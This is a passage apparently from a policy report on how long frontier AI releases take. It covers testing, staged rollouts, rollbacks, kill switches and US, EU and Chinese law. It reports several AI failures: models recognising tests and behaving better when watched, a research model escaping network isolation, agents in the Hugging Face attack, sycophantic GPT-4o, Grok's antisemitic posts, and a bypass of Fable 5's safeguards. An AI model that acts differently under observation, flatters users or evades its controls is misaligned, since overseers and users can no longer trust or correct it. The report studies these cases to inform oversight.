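A faster model can shorten some of these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly 75 minutes per OSWorld task, and Astra took about 40. If a week-long test consists of a fixed number of steps, a model that works twice as fast can finish in three and a half days. The gain disappears if the model has to wait for a person's reply or a laboratory result. Testers can simulate the reply, but the artificial setting may make it easier for the model to recognise the test.

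People also need time to make sense of a surprise. After OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it took 25 days to reach a firm finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company gathered more evidence and ran further tests in between. The tests may have been running for only a small part of that time.

Even an urgent safety judgement can take more than a few minutes. If a monitor reports that an OpenAI model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. These rules apply to training, testing and internal use, but checking one such alert on Larch's last morning could take three times as long as its whole release gap.

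| Work | A reported time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | About 40 minutes per OSWorld task for Astra | More machines, until every trial runs at once |
| Expert red-teaming | Under a week for some o3 testers, six months for GPT-4 | More testers, though some attacks take time to discover |
| Trials with volunteers | Up to two days in Anthropic's 2025 trial | A shorter task, which tests less |
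| Deciding whether Astra was Critical | 25 days | Gathering the evidence earlier |
| Outside evaluation | Four months for Apollo's team at OpenAI | A narrower set of questions |

Most of this work can run in parallel, so the total time is closer to that of the longest task than to the sum of all of them. It can also finish before the beta ends. Repairs are harder to finish by then. Suppose a tester finds a serious fault in Larch on the last morning, engineers need two days to find the cause, and further training takes three. The developer can repeat the 100-minute automated test on the new weights that afternoon, but if it also repeats a week-long test, the gap grows from ten minutes to at least 12 days.

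### Testing an earlier checkpoint

A developer can start the slow tests before training ends by using an earlier checkpoint. Suppose Larch's red-teamers need eight weeks. If they wait for the final weights on 2 February, they finish on 30 March. If they start on 8 December with that day's checkpoint, they finish on 2 February and might need three more days to check that the final weights behave the same way. That would add three days of testing but cut the wait after training from eight weeks to three days.

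Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can choose a checkpoint to assess during development if the model might be dangerous before release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows risk assessment throughout a model's life, including after deployment. The company's new outside assessors will also have access to checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

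The method fails when the final model differs from the earlier version in a way that matters, and a quick comparison can miss the difference. If the last weeks of training introduced a fault that appears once in 100,000 requests, a comparison on 10,000 requests would have only about a 10% chance of triggering it.

Late training is often meant to change how a model behaves, so the final version can be expected to differ from earlier ones. The early version of Anthropic's Model 3 that METR examined was better at AI research than the version on sale. Testing the early version therefore overstated that ability. This is safer than missing a dangerous ability, which would happen if the early version couldn't plan a cyberattack but the final one could.

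To find out how much a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI also tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may be a separate variant from the one it releases. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't show how well refusals work in the version customers will get, so testers have to check those separately and as late as possible.

If the final weights behave differently from the tested checkpoint, the developer can repeat the automated tests quickly, but repeating eight weeks of red-teaming would use up all the time saved by starting early. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to treat the old red-teaming result as good enough, and outsiders can't easily judge whether that is justified unless the developer reports which checkpoint each test used.

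### What if the model knows it is a test?

Automated testing depends on the quality of its questions and grading. According to Kumari, Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that tests with a single question can miss a model that refuses at first but gives in after several follow-ups. In one example, the user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless unless it is read with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's remedy is to have another AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and to fail the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This method is still automatic, but each trial takes longer than asking a single question.

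AI graders make mistakes too. They may favour long answers or models from their own company, and may pass an answer that contains dangerous information because it also contains a warning. Running 300,000 trials won't reveal a kind of failure that the grader misses every time. People can check a sample of the grader's decisions, but reading 1,000 of them at a minute each takes nearly 17 hours of work.

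A more serious problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave better than it would in real use. Safety testers reportedly found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time. Suppose Larch recognises half of its 300,000 trials and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150,000 show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, so the bound for real use is 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If it recognises every trial, a perfect score gives no bound for real use, and the developer can't solve this by adding machines.

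OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment results show. It also reports that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes the problem worse because a model's written reasoning is one of the main places testers can see that it suspects a test. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and setting limits that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express. Such a limit is quick to apply but could cause a long delay, since the developer might have to build more realistic tests before continuing.

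Tests based on real work should be harder for the model to recognise as tests, which is an advantage of OpenAI's simulation with internal coding tasks. But those tasks come from the company's own employees, and customers will use the model for other things. A beta test is closer to customers' use because outsiders give the model their own work, though it takes as long as that work does.

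## What happens when a faulty release reaches everyone, and can it be undone?

A beta test has few testers and lasts a limited time, so some of a model's faults appear only after it goes on sale. The harm from such a fault depends heavily on how many people have the model when someone notices it. A developer can keep that number down by releasing the model gradually.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and widens it step by step. Suppose Larch is about to replace an older model behind a popular chatbot:

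1. The old model keeps running. The routing software picks 1% of users at random, sends them to Larch, and leaves everyone else where they were.
2. Staff compare the two groups over the same hours, looking at error messages, complaints and how often the safety classifiers block an answer. A network failure affects both groups, so a difference between them probably comes from Larch.
3. Staff check the results against stop rules, which the developer wrote before the rollout began. One rule might be to stop if Larch's users report twice as many harmful answers as the others.
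4. If the results break no rule, Larch goes to 10% of users, then half, then everyone, with a wait at each size.
5. If they do break one, the developer sends everyone back to the old model. This is a rollback, and it works only while the old model is still loaded on enough machines.

The release gap ends with the first sale, so expanding the release gradually after that doesn't lengthen the gap. Larch's developer could start selling it ten minutes after the beta test and still take two weeks to reach everyone. A very short gap is much less worrying if the first stage of the release reaches few people.

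### How many people does a fault reach?

Suppose the chatbot handles 100 million sessions an hour, Larch has a fault that appears in 1 session out of 10,000, and staff need three hours to notice it. If everyone has Larch:

100 million ÷ 10,000 = 10,000 faulty sessions an hour

10,000 × 3 hours = 30,000 faulty sessions

If only 1% of sessions use Larch, the same fault affects 300.

| Share of sessions using Larch | Faulty sessions in three hours | Time until ten faults have occurred |
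|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 3.6 seconds |
| 10% | 3,000 | 36 seconds |
| 1% | 300 | 6 minutes |

The last column shows the drawback of small stages. Evidence of a fault arrives a hundred times more slowly at 1% than at full release, so the developer has to wait longer before widening the release. For a rarer fault that appears in 1 session out of 10 million, ten cases would take an hour to appear at full release and more than four days at 1%. A developer that widens the release after an hour at 1% has about a 90% chance of having seen no cases.

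Staff also don't hear about every fault. If one affected user in a hundred complains, about 1,000 people will have encountered the fault by the time ten complaints arrive, which takes six minutes at full release and ten hours at 1%. The small stage limits the number of people affected only after that, while staff read the complaints, work out what they mean and decide what to do. Each hour they take adds 10,000 faulty sessions at full release but only 100 at 1%.

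Releasing a model to a random 1% of accounts is also poor protection against attackers, because they can open many accounts. Someone who opens 100 has a 63% chance of getting the new model on at least one. For a model that can plan cyberattacks, choosing the first customers by name is safer, as Anthropic did with the Mythos preview and OpenAI did with Astra.

### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new software on the system that sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what followed in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

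A technician missed one of the system's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched that program on. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted traded shares without retesting the old program, which no longer stopped once an order was filled.

After the stock market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the eighth server made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. It later paid another $12 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate safeguards, the SEC (2013) announced.

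Staff could have caught the problem before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, staff rolled back the new software on the seven servers where it was working properly, so the old program began handling orders there too and the losses grew faster.

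Releasing software in stages helps only if the new version does real work at each stage. Knight had installed the software on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but it was for a stock exchange programme that started only on 1 August. Until then, the software handled none of the orders that would have exposed the fault.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a small, faulty data file to customers' Windows computers running its security software, without staging the release. The program that checked such files had a bug and let it through, and computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. The correction worked, but it couldn't reach computers that had already crashed.

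Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. A computer that crashes whenever it starts usually can't download a correction, so technicians had to restart many of them by hand and delete the file. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses among the largest US companies at $5.4 billion. It took ten days for the number of Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

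If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of those computers and taken the same 78 minutes to react, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since promised to release such files in stages.

A frontier model that runs on its developer's servers avoids CrowdStrike's problem, because the developer can change the model for every customer from one place. This supports the argument that AI companies can release quickly and repair later, but being able to do this doesn't help them notice a fault.

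### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and by Friday every user had it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) cited widespread reports that it had supported users' delusions.

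OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update's automated tests generally looked good. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against good test results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

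The A/B test relied partly on how often users gave answers a thumbs up, and OpenAI had also used that feedback to train the update. People often approve of being flattered, so the fault could register as an improvement. Keeping the update at a small share of users for another week would probably have produced more approval.

For two days after the rollout, OpenAI watched how people used the model, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, The Decoder (2025) relayed Sam Altman's update that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

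Even though OpenAI still had the old model and controlled every server, it took about four days after the rollout ended to finish the rollback. It took roughly half of that time to notice the problem.

A more ordinary failure that July was much easier to handle. On the 9th, OpenAI installed a faulty code change. It caused a high error rate in ChatGPT search for about 35 minutes and made one model in the API fail more often for about 20, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). The company rolled the change back, and users could repeat their searches. Software can count failed requests automatically, but somebody has to work out how to measure flattery before software can count it.

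After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is its testers' judgement. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first to get their feedback. Both changes could delay releases.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly to people on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some of the software around Grok and accidentally restored old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks, sometimes unprompted.

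According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the change was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, and staff began investigating as soon as they saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July. The change went live at 11 p.m., so the shutdown came at 3 p.m., at least three hours after staff saw the problem. They spent some of their time running experiments to find out which lines of the instructions were responsible, which they needed to know to repair Grok but not to switch it off.

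xAI attributed the problem to old instructions rather than new weights. A change to a model's instructions, like the change to Claude Code's default setting, can reach customers within minutes of its last test and may look too small to need much testing. OpenAI had expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

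Claude Fable 5 went off sale because of a government order. Anthropic had released it on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic released Mythos only to selected partners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The order was an export control, a restriction on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, and came from the US Department of Commerce, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

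The order didn't give details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. It called the order a misunderstanding and objected to withdrawing a model over such a narrow finding when hundreds of millions of people used it.

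This account of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious commercial reason to play down the bypass. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Anthropic still changed the safeguards by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests.

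The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers could use Fable again from 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

Anthropic, government bodies and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order still came three days after it. Anthropic had said at launch that no model's safeguards were likely to be perfect, so a bypass was to be expected. But the company and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious this one was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

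Withdrawing the model also caused problems for customers. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that a business that had standardised on one model could lose it without warning, for an unknown length of time. Anthropic's customers could switch to its other models, which stayed available, but they still had to adapt. A developer's promise to withdraw a faulty model becomes harder to keep as more customers depend on it.

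### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system of the same name, which can stop research models in 35 seconds. Each research job has its own ID. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference software, which checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once staff or a monitoring program orders a stop, the software refuses further requests. The stop takes 35 seconds because the inference software briefly caches earlier permissions, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. If Control Room fails, all the jobs it covers lose access to their models.

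OpenAI's kill switch covers research, while models that customers use have separate shutdown systems. In both cases, a shutdown begins when a person or an automated system orders it. When a research model got round its network isolation in September 2026, OpenAI's monitors detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut the run down about two and a half hours later. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it didn't, there was confusion about whether to stop it.

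In the Larch example, a full release produces 10,000 faulty sessions an hour, so 30,000 occur in the three hours it takes to notice the fault. Stopping the release takes 35 seconds, which adds about 97 more. Noticing the fault an hour earlier would therefore prevent about 100 times as many faulty sessions as making the stop instant. The speed of the stop matters more when a rollback is slow. If users move back to the old model evenly over 24 hours, about as long as OpenAI needed with GPT-4o, another 120,000 faulty sessions occur during the rollback.

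Better monitoring can reveal a faulty release sooner, but it takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its research models uses roughly 20% as much inference computing as the work being monitored. Monitors also have to be designed to detect the right kind of problem. One designed to detect cyberattacks would not have flagged GPT-4o's flattery.

### Is it enough that developers can correct mistakes quickly?

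There is a reasonable case for releasing early and correcting later, because customers find faults that nobody thought to test for. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI accepted that its tests would not catch everything. Another month of the same tests would have missed the update's sycophancy. If only real use can reveal a fault, waiting longer to release the model just delays the fault's discovery.

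But this supports an early release to a few people rather than to everyone at once. A small first stage also lets the developer learn from real use, though it delays some sales. Releasing to everyone in order to learn makes sense only if the fault is too rare to appear in a small stage and the developer is confident that it will do little harm when it does appear.

How much harm remains after a rollback depends on the fault. The failed searches of July 2025 left almost none. Going back to the old GPT-4o ended the flattery, but anyone who had followed the faulty version's advice to act on impulse still had to live with the result. Grok's posts stayed on X until xAI removed them, and other people could have copied them by then. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reported that xAI was still removing them on 9 July.

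Dangerous information is worse, because one disclosure may be enough to cause a disaster. If Larch's fault is that it sometimes gives working instructions for a nerve agent, a 1% release cuts the number of disclosures in three hours from 30,000 to 300, which is still a disaster. The developer has to find a fault like that before the first sale or give access only to people it trusts.

A rollback also doesn't undo the actions an AI agent has already taken. Switching off Knight's trading system, a much simpler program, didn't get the company its money back. Similarly, if Larch has been paying invoices for customers and has sent some of the money to a fraudster, the old model will pay the next invoice correctly but won't recover the lost money. A customer with good backups can restore a deleted file, but somebody first has to find out which files the agent deleted.

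A developer can't roll back a release once it has published the model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, so anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy and run it. If the company found a dangerous fault, it could remove the files from its page and publish a repaired version, but it couldn't make people delete the old one. Classifiers on the developer's servers don't screen requests to copies run elsewhere, and users can train their copies to stop refusing dangerous requests.

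A developer can still release a model's weights in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing progressively larger versions over nearly nine months. A developer can also sell access through its own servers first and publish the weights months later, which gives customers time to find faults while a rollback is still possible.

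## What do present laws let governments do before a release?

Some of the harm a model causes remains after a developer withdraws it, so it matters whether a government can stop a dangerous model before it goes on sale. That depends on what the developer must file, how early, who reads it, and whether they can block the release. In the United States and the European Union, a developer can file most of the paperwork on launch day and doesn't need permission to sell the model, while China requires approval first.

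### Three American states

California acted first, with its legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The law has been in force since January 2026 and covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a report, which can be a system card, on their websites "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because the model helped someone make a biological weapon.

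The developer doesn't have to send this report to any official, and nobody has to approve it. The bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks, so a company whose own rules require little testing can report little testing and still comply.

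Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If Larch's developer promises in its framework to do eight weeks of red-teaming before every release, skipping the red-teaming would break the law. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law appears to let the developer drop the promise on 1 September, release Larch on 2 September and publish the new framework on 1 October.

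The deadline for the report depends on what counts as deployment. The California Legislature defined it as making a model available to a third party for use, but excluded access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Larch's testers are looking for faults, so the report isn't due until the sale on 2 September. If they were paying from 1 June and using Larch for their own work, the report would probably be due that day. The Mythos preview would probably count as deployment too, because the partners were using the model to find flaws in their own software.

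California's Office of Emergency Services may learn about a model earlier. The developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Larch's programmers began using the model on 9 February, so a summary could reach the office in May, almost four months before the sale. The office must keep the summary confidential, and the act gives it no power to stop the release.

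New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). It requires much the same report at the same time. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds one condition before release. A large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file at a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The developer must also pay its share of the office's costs.

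This is the closest any of the three states comes to a precondition for release. The statute requires the statement to include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not test results. The office can require more information, but the statement lasts up to two years unless something material changes, so a company could release a dozen models on one filing.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. It too allows the developer to publish its report at the moment of deployment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the main difference is that only Illinois requires independent audits.

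The audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Auditors must have no financial interest in the company and must get access to unredacted documents. They check once a year whether the company has complied with the act, including by following its own framework, and the company then has 30 days to publish the auditors' findings. If a model goes on sale the day after an audit ends, the next audit may be a year away. An audit can show that a company habitually skips tests, which should affect later releases, but it doesn't clear a particular model for sale.

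These state laws may not last in their present form. Ropes & Gray (2026) describes an earlier executive order that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and a March 2026 White House proposal for a single national standard. Pillsbury reports that a bipartisan draft bill published in June would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### The federal order of June 2026

The federal government has asked for access to models before release but hasn't required it. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Dario Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, welcomed the order, which it said moved "incrementally" towards a greater role for government.

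The order gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a process with four parts:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
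4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

Agencies must set up the process for early government access, but developers can choose not to use it. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) advises developers to decide whether, when and on what terms to take part. The 30-day access period is a maximum, so a developer could offer access for one afternoon and still meet the terms. Earlier drafts of the order specified 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

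Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although some press accounts describe them as running up to the public release. The public could wait much longer, as it did for Mythos, which partners got two months earlier. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

The order also cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing or approval before release. But it leaves intact the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used an export control to force Fable 5 off the market, after the model had been released. An export control doesn't obviously require a model to be on sale already, so if officials had learned of the bypass a week earlier, they might have tried to use one then. Early access can give officials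 that kind of knowledge, which makes it valuable to a government even without the power to refuse a release.

The Fable case also gives developers a reason to offer agencies early access voluntarily. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales after the launch, when customers were already relying on the model. If an agency with early access raises the same concern before release, the developer can repair the safeguard before anybody depends on the model. This incentive is weaker than a legal duty, and it is weakest for a developer that expects the agency to find a problem.

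### Testing by invitation

The federal government was already testing some models before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release. Its main concerns are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, does similar work. It also depends on developers for access, and neither body can forbid the sale of a model.

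Companies rarely publish how long government testers had. GPT-6 Astra first went on sale 27 days after OpenAI said it would ask government agencies to test it, so an agency that got access in response had at most 27 days to test the model before release. An agency with an existing agreement could have started sooner, and one that spent a week arranging secure access would have had at most 20 days.

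In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". Signatories agreed to have outsiders assess their safety controls. ITPro reports that OpenAI cited this commitment in November when it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Such work can uncover a problem months before a launch. The agreements, as ITPro describes them, give the evaluators access to OpenAI's systems but no veto over its releases.

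### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Both can happen long before training ends, so the Commission's AI Office may know about a model months before it goes on sale. But the notice mainly has to show that the model meets the threshold, and an early notice can't include results from tests run later.

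The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, and keep technical documents that the AI Office can demand. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim version first.

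Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers go well beyond those in the American state laws, and the Commission could in principle use them before a first sale. But the developer doesn't have to wait for the Commission to respond before releasing a model, and officials need evidence of a serious risk before they act. If the report containing that evidence arrives with the launch, customers will already have the model when officials decide whether to order its withdrawal.

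### China

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company submits details of its training data, its safeguards and its own test results. Officials examine the file, can test the model themselves, and can withhold acceptance, so the filing functions as an approval.

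The required tests are fairly small. A 2024 technical standard calls for the company to write at least 2,000 test questions, draw 1,000 at random, and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. A computer could generate those answers in minutes, but official review takes longer, and the company can't speed it up by buying more machines.

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, 168 days later. Invited testers used it in the meantime. Regulators were still writing the rules for much of that period, and Baidu kept improving the model, so 168 days overstates the length of a routine review.

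China's approval system is also a poor template for checking catastrophic risk. The standard's first category of unacceptable answers is content that violates "core socialist values", so a model can fail for political reasons unrelated to cyberattacks or weapons. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and some of the most capable models stay internal for months.

### A sale at 10:10

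Suppose Larch's developer finishes a successor, Larch 2, and the laws haven't changed. On 1 February 2028, executives sign the release at 10:00 and the first customer pays at 10:10. The developer is a large American company that has signed the EU code and trained Larch 2 with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also wants to sell in China, which the leading American developers don't currently do.

| Duty | Deadline | Who receives it | Can it hold up the sale? |
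|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice that the model is above the threshold | During training | AI Office | No |
| New York disclosure statement | On file before the sale | New York's new office | Yes, if it is missing or out of date |
| Early access under the federal order | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | No |
| Risk report for California, New York and Illinois | 10:10 | The public | Only until the developer publishes it |
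| Report under the EU code | 10:10 | AI Office | No |
| China's assessment and filing | Before public service in China | Internet regulator | Yes, in China |
| Incident reports | After an incident | State agencies and the AI Office | No |
| Illinois audit | Once a year | The public and Illinois officials | No |

All three states accept a system card, so one document published at 10:10 can satisfy them all. The developer sends the EU report at the same time. The New York statement has been on file since the previous year. None of the American or European duties therefore takes up any of the ten minutes between sign-off and sale, but the company has to write the reports beforehand, as Anthropic and OpenAI did before their launches on the same day in February 2026.

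Larch 2 can go on sale in China at 10:10 too if the Chinese regulator finished in January and the model hasn't changed since, but not if the regulator hasn't finished. A legal approval lengthens the release gap only when the developer can't get it before testing ends, as the nuclear regulator's early finding for Vogtle also showed.

Some duties begin only after a safety incident. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it has occurred, and Illinois has the same limit. California allows 15 days from discovery. All three states shorten the limit to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code sets limits of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

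The states define such incidents narrowly. An incident must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 wouldn't have qualified. The break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified as deception, but the definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and lawyers could dispute whether the cyber evaluation was such a test.

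### Reading the report after the launch

A report published at launch is still useful. The developer has to finish its assessments before summarising them, and the state laws penalise materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Customers can compare the tests with their own needs, and outside researchers can try to reproduce the results. If the model later causes harm, a court will have a written record of what the company claimed to know.

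To prevent the harm, an overseer needs the report earlier. Suppose a California official opens Larch 2's system card at 10:10, and it has 70 pages, about as many as Astra's. At two minutes a page, the official finishes at 12:30. If customers send 100 million requests a day, they send nearly 10 million in that time. The official may notice that the red-teamers tested an old checkpoint, but still has to ask the company why, get an expert's opinion, and persuade the Attorney General to go to court, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

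The developer may also have redacted the information an official needs. All three states allow redactions to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Some redactions are sensible, since a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers. But an official reading the public version can't easily tell whether a redaction was justified or just convenient for the developer.

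### The case for acting afterwards

Many people would prefer governments to act mainly after a release, through lawsuits, incident reports and penalties. Regulators often know less about a product than its maker does, and they have to guess which faults will matter. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because its test results looked good, although some of its expert testers had doubts, and a government reviewer reading the same results would probably have approved it. Prior approval also delays every harmless release, including updates that repair security flaws, to catch a few dangerous ones. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test carefully, even for dangers no official has thought of.

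Amodei explains Anthropic's earlier support for transparency laws in a similar way. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows the strengths of this approach. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that OpenAI had failed to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he relied on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. These laws are much older than frontier AI, so he didn't have to wait for a legislature to foresee that agents might break out of a test. One of the two models involved hadn't been released, so a rule requiring approval before release would not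 have prevented the attack.

The suit could also affect what OpenAI does before future releases. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the case yet.

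A lawsuit is a slow remedy, though. Bonta filed the suit 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and a company can release several more models in that time. A judgment could take years.

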